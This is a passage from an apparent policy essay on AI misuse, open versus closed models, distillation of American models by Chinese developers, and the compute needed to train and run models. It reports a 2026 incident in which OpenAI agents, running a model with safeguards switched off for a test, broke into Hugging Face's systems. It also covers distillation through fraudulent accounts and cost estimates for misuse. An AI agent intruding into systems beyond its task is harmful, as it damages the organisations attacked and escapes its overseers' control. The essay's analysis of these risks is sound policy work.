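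The cost of these preparations is uncertain. Toner, who says she is an expert in neither field, offers her list as a sketch, without prices. Kapoor and Narayanan expect "significant investment" but consider it far less burdensome than strictly enforcing limits on who may have AI. They give no figures for either, so the comparison is hard to check. Preparation is useful even if AI is never misused, since backup power and a stock of masks also help a hospital in a storm or a natural epidemic.

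### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is whether a capability that everyone has helps attackers or defenders more. Spreading a model widely may make people safer if the balance favours defenders, but if it favours attackers, preparation has to make up the difference. Signatories of the July 2026 letter on open models argued that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to their attackers' models, according to CBS News. Amodei replied in his post for Anthropic that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

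Computer security offers the best evidence for the letter's side. For years, programmers have used fuzzers, tools that automatically feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools search for flaws at a scale no human could match, and that anyone, including criminals, can download them for free. Fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool because the people who maintain a program know it better than outsiders and can examine it more thoroughly. A defender who repairs a flaw also protects every customer who installs the repair.

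Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was rough. When viruses and worms first spread over the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The eventual balance between attackers and defenders may matter less to a hospital than what happens in the first two years. When a fuzzer reports a crash, somebody still has to work out how to exploit it, whereas an AI agent may be able to carry out the rest of the attack. The history supports giving defenders these tools early, but it can't show that defenders will keep up with automated attackers.

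### The open model that Hugging Face used

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which put the argument to the test. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, the responders had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. The closed models' safeguards blocked this work because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

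The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords left the company's systems. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said the closed models had also been slower and more expensive.

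People drew different lessons from this. Clement Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". The analyst Shrenik Kothari thought developers should decide more carefully who gets which abilities, without removing the safeguards, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. In its disclosure, Hugging Face was more cautious than Delangue. The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

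The cautious reading seems right, because one successful investigation by a company unusually skilled at running AI models cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. Nobody needs permission to use an open model such as GLM-5.2, but that includes criminals, and earlier vetting could have made a closed model available to the company too. The attackers were also using a model whose safeguards OpenAI itself had switched off for a test, not a published model without safeguards.

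### Amodei's objection about biology

Amodei agrees that defenders have some hope of keeping up in computer security if the work is funded, but biology worries him far more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a virus spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people very quickly. In his July post he called defence against such a virus a multi-year task even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

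Suppose an attacker infects ten people and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 100 days, or 20 doublings, there would be about 10 million infections. Designing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine in 100 days would be extremely fast, but the vaccine would still come too late for most of those people. If masks, cleaner air and early detection slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be about 10,000 infections after the same 100 days. These numbers are invented, and no real epidemic grows so steadily, but the example suggests that measures which slow a disease from the start help more than an emergency vaccine programme alone.

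Amodei also fears that AI will let people without specialist skills make biological weapons. The people who most want to kill strangers usually lack those skills, and people who have them usually have careers and a lot to lose. A model that guided an attacker through every step would remove the skill barrier. He admits that many such attackers may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

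Narayanan and Kapoor reply that terrorists can already find information about biological weapons online, and that restricting materials and equipment works whether or not an attacker uses AI. This is persuasive for the period before a weapon exists, because how fast a virus could spread doesn't matter if nobody will sell the attacker the DNA to make it. Amodei's asymmetry is hard to dispute once a virus has been released. Much therefore depends on whether an attacker needs anything that a supplier can refuse to sell. Amodei thinks someone using a sufficiently capable model may need only widely available materials. If so, screening would stop fewer attacks, and keeping the model itself from spreading would matter more.

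### Whether preparation can replace controls

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about computer security and Amodei is right about biology, developers should treat AI's abilities in the two fields differently. They should give hacking skills to defenders early and accept that everyone else will have them soon afterwards. They should hold back help with dangerous pathogens for as long as they can, while governments build up screening, stockpiles and detection.

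The same model can have both software skills and hazardous knowledge of biology, so publishing its weights to help software defenders also releases that knowledge. Filtering hazardous biology out of an open model's training data could help separate the two, at least against the unskilled attackers Amodei describes. Developers of closed models could separate them by checking their customers.

None of these advocates wants to rely on preparation alone. Toner supports short delays, and Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls and recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to rejecting controls, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start, and they regard chip export controls as a modest step. They disagree with people who would stop the spread mostly about whether controls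 can last and how intrusive they may become. Preparation needs the time that controls provide, especially in biology, but if nobody uses that time to prepare, controls only postpone an attack.

Preparation is also much less effective against some adversaries. Toner limits her argument to misuse by groups such as terrorists, and excludes AI systems that escape human control. Masks and repaired software would not stop a state from using AI to repress its own people. Narayanan and Kapoor's wider idea of resilience includes protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy, which could help against a leader who takes power gradually. But protecting those institutions is slow political work. Toner also concedes that her approach may fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years.

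Advocates' assessments of progress differ. In a slide for a World Bank talk, Narayanan described readiness for catastrophic risks as "on track", with work still to do. In 2026 he and Kapoor called the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They explain that preparation needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. DNA screening, for example, restricts no AI model and has the support of Toner, Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no federal law required it.

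## How capabilities have spread so far

The way dangerous capabilities spread affects both how much time there is to prepare and which controls to choose. If they have spread mostly through theft so far, developers should secure their model weights first. Better security would have prevented little of the spread if it came mostly from companies publishing their own models or training on the outputs of a rival's model.

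Publication is by far the best-documented route. Anyone can count the open models on Hugging Face, while theft is harder to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place. But a company has to build a strong model before it can publish one, and it is harder to explain how the publishers, most of them now Chinese, got so close to the frontier.

### Leaks and thefts

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved no break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both developers have since published stronger models, so neither leak mattered for long.

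Intruders and dishonest employees have taken technical secrets from AI companies, but no one has shown that they have taken model weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that held the models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

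At a House hearing in June, witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Representative Ro Khanna sent letters on the subject on 30 September, and reporters covering them noted that few thefts of weights are known.

The lack of publicly known thefts by states is weak evidence that few have happened. The public knows about the LLaMA and Mistral files because the leakers posted them. A state that stole a model would use it quietly, and the developer might never notice, or might say nothing to avoid alarming customers and investors. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year. If each theft independently had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that none of five thefts had become public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

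The conduct of Chinese developers is better evidence about whether Claude's weights have been stolen. Several companies apparently bought Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts. A company that had the weights would have little reason to do this, because it could generate as many answers as its chips allowed. These companies therefore probably had no stolen copy, although an intelligence agency might have one and not share it.

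### Distillation

The most detailed account of this buying, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba involved nearly 5,000 accounts.

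Some of the developers' requests to Claude produced worked solutions that they could train on directly. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In other requests, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, which is good material for teaching a model to reason.

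Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also concluded that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models and so does not show that chip controls have failed, a conclusion that suits its long support for those controls.

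The American government's claims have become firmer. On 22 July Kratsios said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for copying American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Seven weeks later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the accusation without the "may". The advisory names the companies that Anthropic had accused in February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. It says that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development. By the middle of 2026, Zhipu alone had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,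 CISA warns* (2026).

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the models it lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, and most of the others also appeared after DeepSeek had first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can run at home.

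The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3, because of the June shutdown. Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of K3's pretraining by then. Fable's answers could have improved K3's post-training, but they can hardly be the source of most of its abilities. Older Claude models, which the agencies say Moonshot had been copying since mid-2025, could have contributed more.

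China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to AP. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the US advisory provided no evidence. The objection has some force, since the advisory lists the models and skills each company allegedly copied but does not explain how the agencies traced the requests.

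The commerce ministry called the accusation baseless but defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). So it disputed the scale and the wrongdoing more than the practice. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese developers publish many of those models for others to use, whereas the agencies describe distillation through false accounts and in breach of the seller's terms.

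### How much distillation contributed

Neither government has said how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the most careful independent estimate, though it calls the evidence patchy. Its guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less.

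DeepSeek used the answers of its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a method called distillation. On MATH, a test of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the larger Qwen model 62.1%, and the smaller one 33.8%. The small models learned mathematics much more readily than science, so a single benchmark can greatly overstate the power of distillation.

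Distilling a model doesn't take many of its answers. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would have given it about 26 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 only about 1.2 billion. On Anthropic's figures, MiniMax and Moonshot had more than enough to improve a model considerably, while DeepSeek's campaign looks too small to explain much of the company's progress unless it took a great deal more from other American developers.

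The savings from distillation have to make up for a large disadvantage in computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made each company's computing go four times as far, a tenfold gap would shrink to two and a half times. Each company would still need to run its own reinforcement learning, which usually means building the practice tasks and the systems to run them. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs. A company that relied mainly on copying would have less need to experiment, so the agencies probably overstate distillation's role when they describe it as the core of Chinese development.

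A distiller is also limited to copying the answers it receives. Fable passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which may be one reason why K3 was poor at hacking but good at so much else. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable on 12. K3 did poorly when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried it on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, though it still did better than any earlier open model. Its safeguards blocked none of the work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

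That protection did not last long, if it was the cause. By September, Zhipu had given up on Fable and turned to distilling another company's model. That month, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. The House Homeland Security Committee relays this report without naming the developer, who presumably competes with Zhipu. The committee adds that NIST, the US standards agency, called the model the most capable open one yet at hacking, which supports the claim that it is very capable but not the comparison with Mythos. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from copied answers.

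To make distillation less worthwhile, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for accounts that are active day and night and to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Developers could also route suspects' requests to weaker models without telling them. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get the same treatment and might act on a bad answer, which matters more for a hospital than for an advertising copywriter.

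### Publication and independent work

Developers also catch up by working out for themselves how a rival did something, and knowing that it works helps them decide where to spend their effort. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

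Developers can build on weights that others have published. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, published in aiproem, cites unnamed people in the industry who say that Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek releases a strong base model and everyone else improves it with post-training. Anonymous opinion is poor evidence for how much this matters, but the mechanism is clear enough, since Cursor also used post-training to improve one of Moonshot's models.

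Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best model in the world was last not clearly better.

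How far open models lag depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and used a generous test, counting an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

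Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately, because a model can be close to the frontier overall but further behind at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones that a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI thinks that one would take a human expert about 20 hours.

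AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in its longer tests because they used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much cheaper to run, at an estimated $1.19 for a full run on a simulated network compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although it did not get as far.

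Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the measure used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute, compared the model's overall abilities with GPT-5.2's (CAISI, 2026), while *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

| Yardstick for GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
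| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall abilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Several errors make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Open developers seem to tune their models harder for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch AI's average lag from four months to nearly eight. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so open models are further behind the best that exist than a comparison with models on sale suggests. Other factors could make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the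 most out of them, though attackers might, and the LessWrong post notes that outside hosting companies may run them badly and so lower their scores.

An average also hides how unevenly the gap changes. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap. AISI had compared open models with closed models from before the big jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and warned that its result could not predict how soon open models would make the same jump. If the report about Zhipu's September model is right, they took about five months. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded from this that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but five months is well within the range that AISI had already measured.

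The next jump in capabilities may not become public as quickly. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discussed were until recently almost always Meta's, and that in the year to February 2026 they all came from China. The measured lag between open and closed models therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies, which can change. Meta has moved towards closed models and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while the House committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the leading publishers stopped releasing their models, the lag would grow even if Chinese developers were improving as fast as ever.

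### What a few months are worth

Stealing a closed model gives the thief an advantage only until open models catch up. If open models trail by five months, someone who steals a closed model two months after its release is three months ahead of people who wait. Most criminals wouldn't take the trouble for that. A state that always wants the newest model would have to steal repeatedly, which gives the developer more chances to catch it. Theft is worth more when the model has an ability that no open developer ever releases, because waiting would never provide it.

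American limits on publication could delay the spread of capabilities by roughly the same few months, unless China adopted them too. The record on distillation better supports checking customers. Every campaign that Anthropic described needed accounts, and the developer could see the requests. Blocking those requests would slow the companies that publish their models, so it might lengthen the lag for everyone who downloads them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a severalfold reduction in computation does not convert directly into months.

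AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, like Toner's adaptation buffer. A few months help far more with fixing software than with developing vaccines. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology, and AISI says its hacking results do not carry over to other abilities.

In late September and early October, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used an openly available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that a model some months behind the best is good enough to break into badly defended systems. It doesn't prove that published weights were essential, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models.

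A short lag should only partly reassure people who fear those already in control. Outsiders measure the lag against released models, but a plotter inside a company would use its unreleased ones. People with this fear also expect even a short lead to be worth more once AI speeds up AI research. The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, which depends on chips.

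## How much compute an adversary needs

A chip shortage stops an adversary only if its plans require many chips, and training a model requires far more than running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He would rather stop a dangerous model from being trained than try to contain it afterwards.

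Anyone who can download or steal a good enough model doesn't need the compute to train one. Training compute therefore matters mostly for abilities that no open model has, and for states and companies that want a model of their own. The compute needed to run a model matters to everyone who uses one on their own machines.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips improved only about fourfold in computation per dollar over those years, so most of the saving came from better methods.

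Estimates of how fast the compute needed for language models falls differ a great deal. The lowest well-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), slightly less than a threefold fall each year.

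Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, and assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k × log F + b,

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the value of k rests on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

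The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each of several levels of ability, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median line implies a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement implies about 60-fold. The average depends heavily on a few odd results, since the line for one level implies a fall of nearly 30,000-fold per year. Scher expects the true rate to be about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

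The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study counted only pretraining. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled, whereas Scher included them because he wanted to know how little compute a follower needs to reach a level others have already reached. Scher's question is more relevant here because an adversary is usually a follower and has no reason to avoid distillation. His method probably overstates how fast the compute requirement falls, since newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks and often do more computation when they respond. One critic who raised these points and called the method unreliable still forecast that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall thirteenfold over the following year, compared with Scher's forecast of twentyfold.

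Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, who contributed to some of the earlier estimates of this rate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Tenfold is a reasonable working figure for an adversary who can learn from others, but it is too uncertain for a policy to depend on its being exactly right.

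The differences between the estimates matter because they compound. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log r years to fall tenfold.

| Fall in computation each year | Time to a tenfold fall | Time to a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

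A thousandfold fall in the compute needed to train a frontier model would bring one within reach of Toner's "eight chips in a basement". Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At the slowest rate in the table, the owner of the eight chips would have to wait a little more than six years before a year of training could produce the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation model. At the fastest rate, the wait would be under two years.

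Researchers have seen falls of that size, but only for modest abilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers, the least compute used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year, after correcting for lucky guesses. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A model that scores 15% is not much use to a weapons maker, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for harder abilities will fall as quickly.

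Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as a training run grows: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the study's small experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study's figures for large models are uncertain because they are extrapolated to runs at least 100,000 times larger than any it carried out. If the study is right, the owner of eight chips will have to wait longer than the table suggests.

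Chip controls could reduce the amount of compute an adversary needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that developers facing a long-term limit on computation might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A country cut off from chips would have a strong reason to fund that research, and if it published the results, they would help small groups everywhere.

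### Why the largest developers can stay ahead

Cheaper training does not necessarily help those who are behind catch up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the compute they already have, including the developers with the most chips. These developers will therefore usually reach a new ability first, and will have moved on to more advanced ones by the time a small group reaches it.

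For example, suppose an adversary has a tenth of the leading developer's computing power and never buys another chip. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, the adversary can match the leader's present model in 2.1 years. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, after 2.1 years the leader would be using 29 times as much computation, with the same improved methods, and the adversary's disadvantage would have grown from tenfold to 290-fold.

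Mertens and colleagues found evidence of both effects. While the computation needed for a modest score fell sharply, the computation behind the best models rose about 5,000-fold, and it explains 80 to 90% of their performance. They conclude that a company or country without access to a lot of computing power is likely to fall behind at the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that leading developers may keep some of their improvements secret, which would slow everyone else down. It still predicts that low-budget models will catch up in the long run, as long as some progress is shared.

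These findings support controlling chips in a contest between states, but not against a weapon that requires only a fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities will spread. They hope that leading developers will use their stronger models for defence, but doubt that this will always work in biology. Even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

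They also point out that a lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. If helping a novice make a known pathogen has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually do it as well as the leaders, however many chips the leaders have.

### What it takes to run a large model

The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips could hold them. K3's actual file is slightly larger and needs twelve. The model also needs working memory for the text it has already processed, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Since the chips usually come eight to a server, the practical minimum is two servers, or sixteen chips. That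 is a quarter of what Moonshot recommends for serving K3 efficiently, but an attacker with one or two users can tolerate the inefficiency.

Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. RAND defined five classes of attacker to study the theft of model weights, and their budgets give a rough idea of who could pay this. An amateur with $1,000 could rent the chips for 21 hours, a professional hacker with $10,000 for almost nine days, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million for more than two years. The ransoms that the Justice Department ties to Scattered Spider would cover more than 200 years. A state willing to spend $1 billion could rent about 38,000 chips for a year.

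Money is therefore unlikely to prevent an organised criminal group from running a model as large as K3. Limits on renting chips would do little to stop it either. Sixteen H200s provide about 2% of the computing power that a Chinese company can rent under November's rule before its supplier needs a licence, and a cloud provider would see a group renting that many as an ordinary small customer. The group would still need somebody who can set the system up, but hosting companies and hobbyists publish instructions for open models.

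Many attackers could manage with less compute. A model with 32 billion weights, like the larger of the Qwen models that DeepSeek improved by training them on R1's answers, fills 16 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and fits on a single high-end gaming card. Large models are also becoming cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed score on three demanding benchmarks has been falling about threefold a year because of better methods in open models, and a further 1.3-fold a year because of better hardware. It also reports that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using ten to a hundred times more computation in training. If a developer does this and publishes the resulting model, everyone else, including criminals, gets the savings without paying for the training.

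### How the kind of misuse changes the answer

One copy of a model in memory is enough to get advice from it, but some kinds of misuse need thousands of copies working at once. The table gives rough figures for a model like K3, again at $3 per chip per hour. The volumes of work are invented. The cost of attacking one network is AISI's estimate of about $85 for a full run of Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated network.

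| Misuse | Amount of work | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to one attacker | 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, at 50 tokens a second | 16 chips for 28 hours; about $1,300 |
| A large hacking campaign | One attempt on each of 10,000 networks | About $850,000 |
| Mass surveillance | Reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people | 5,800 chips all year; about $150 million |
| An automated workforce | A million AI workers, each writing 50 tokens a second without a break | 100,000 chips all year; about $2.6 billion |

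K3 uses 200 billion operations per token, so a chip working at 40% of its peak speed can read about 2,000 tokens a second. The surveillance figure is based on that rate. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time, so the last row assumes 500 tokens a second for each chip. These figures could easily be off by several times, but the workforce would still need about two million times as much compute as the advice.

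Chip controls are unlikely to stop a terrorist who wants advice. Even if the price of renting chips rose tenfold, the thousand answers would cost about $13,000. A government that wants to replace its officials or soldiers with AI needs as many chips as the largest training runs, for as long as it wants to stay in power. Davidson and his co-authors feared this kind of workforce. Limits on computing power are therefore more useful against a coup than against a bomb or a virus, though they don't help if the plotter already owns the data centre.

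The two cases in the middle are less clear. Large-scale hacking takes many runs, but a criminal syndicate could afford the $850,000, and the cheaper but weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro would cut the bill to about $12,000. Real networks have defenders, so an attacker would need more attempts than in a simulation. A state could greatly reduce the compute it needs for surveillance by having a small model read every message and pass on only the suspicious ones. A model with 3 billion active weights could do this first reading with about 170 chips, well under the limit in the November rental rule. A chip shortage would then affect how well the state understood what people wrote more than how many people it could watch.

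### More computation for each answer

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more compute on each question, a practice called inference scaling. The model may reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt at a task is independent and has a 1 in 50 chance of success, the model has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

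Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one worked. A hacker quickly finds out whether an attack gained access. Someone who asks for 100 ways to grow a virus may have to test each one in a laboratory, which takes time and materials that more compute can't replace. Making many attempts should therefore help hackers more than it helps people who want to make biological weapons, although longer reasoning could improve a single answer in either field.

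Inference scaling weakens training-compute thresholds, as o1 showed with California's SB 1047, but it may strengthen controls on chips. If a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute on each problem, an attacker with sixteen chips has a weaker tool than a state with thousands, even with the same weights. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference scaling may be possible only on large clusters, which a government might already be monitoring.

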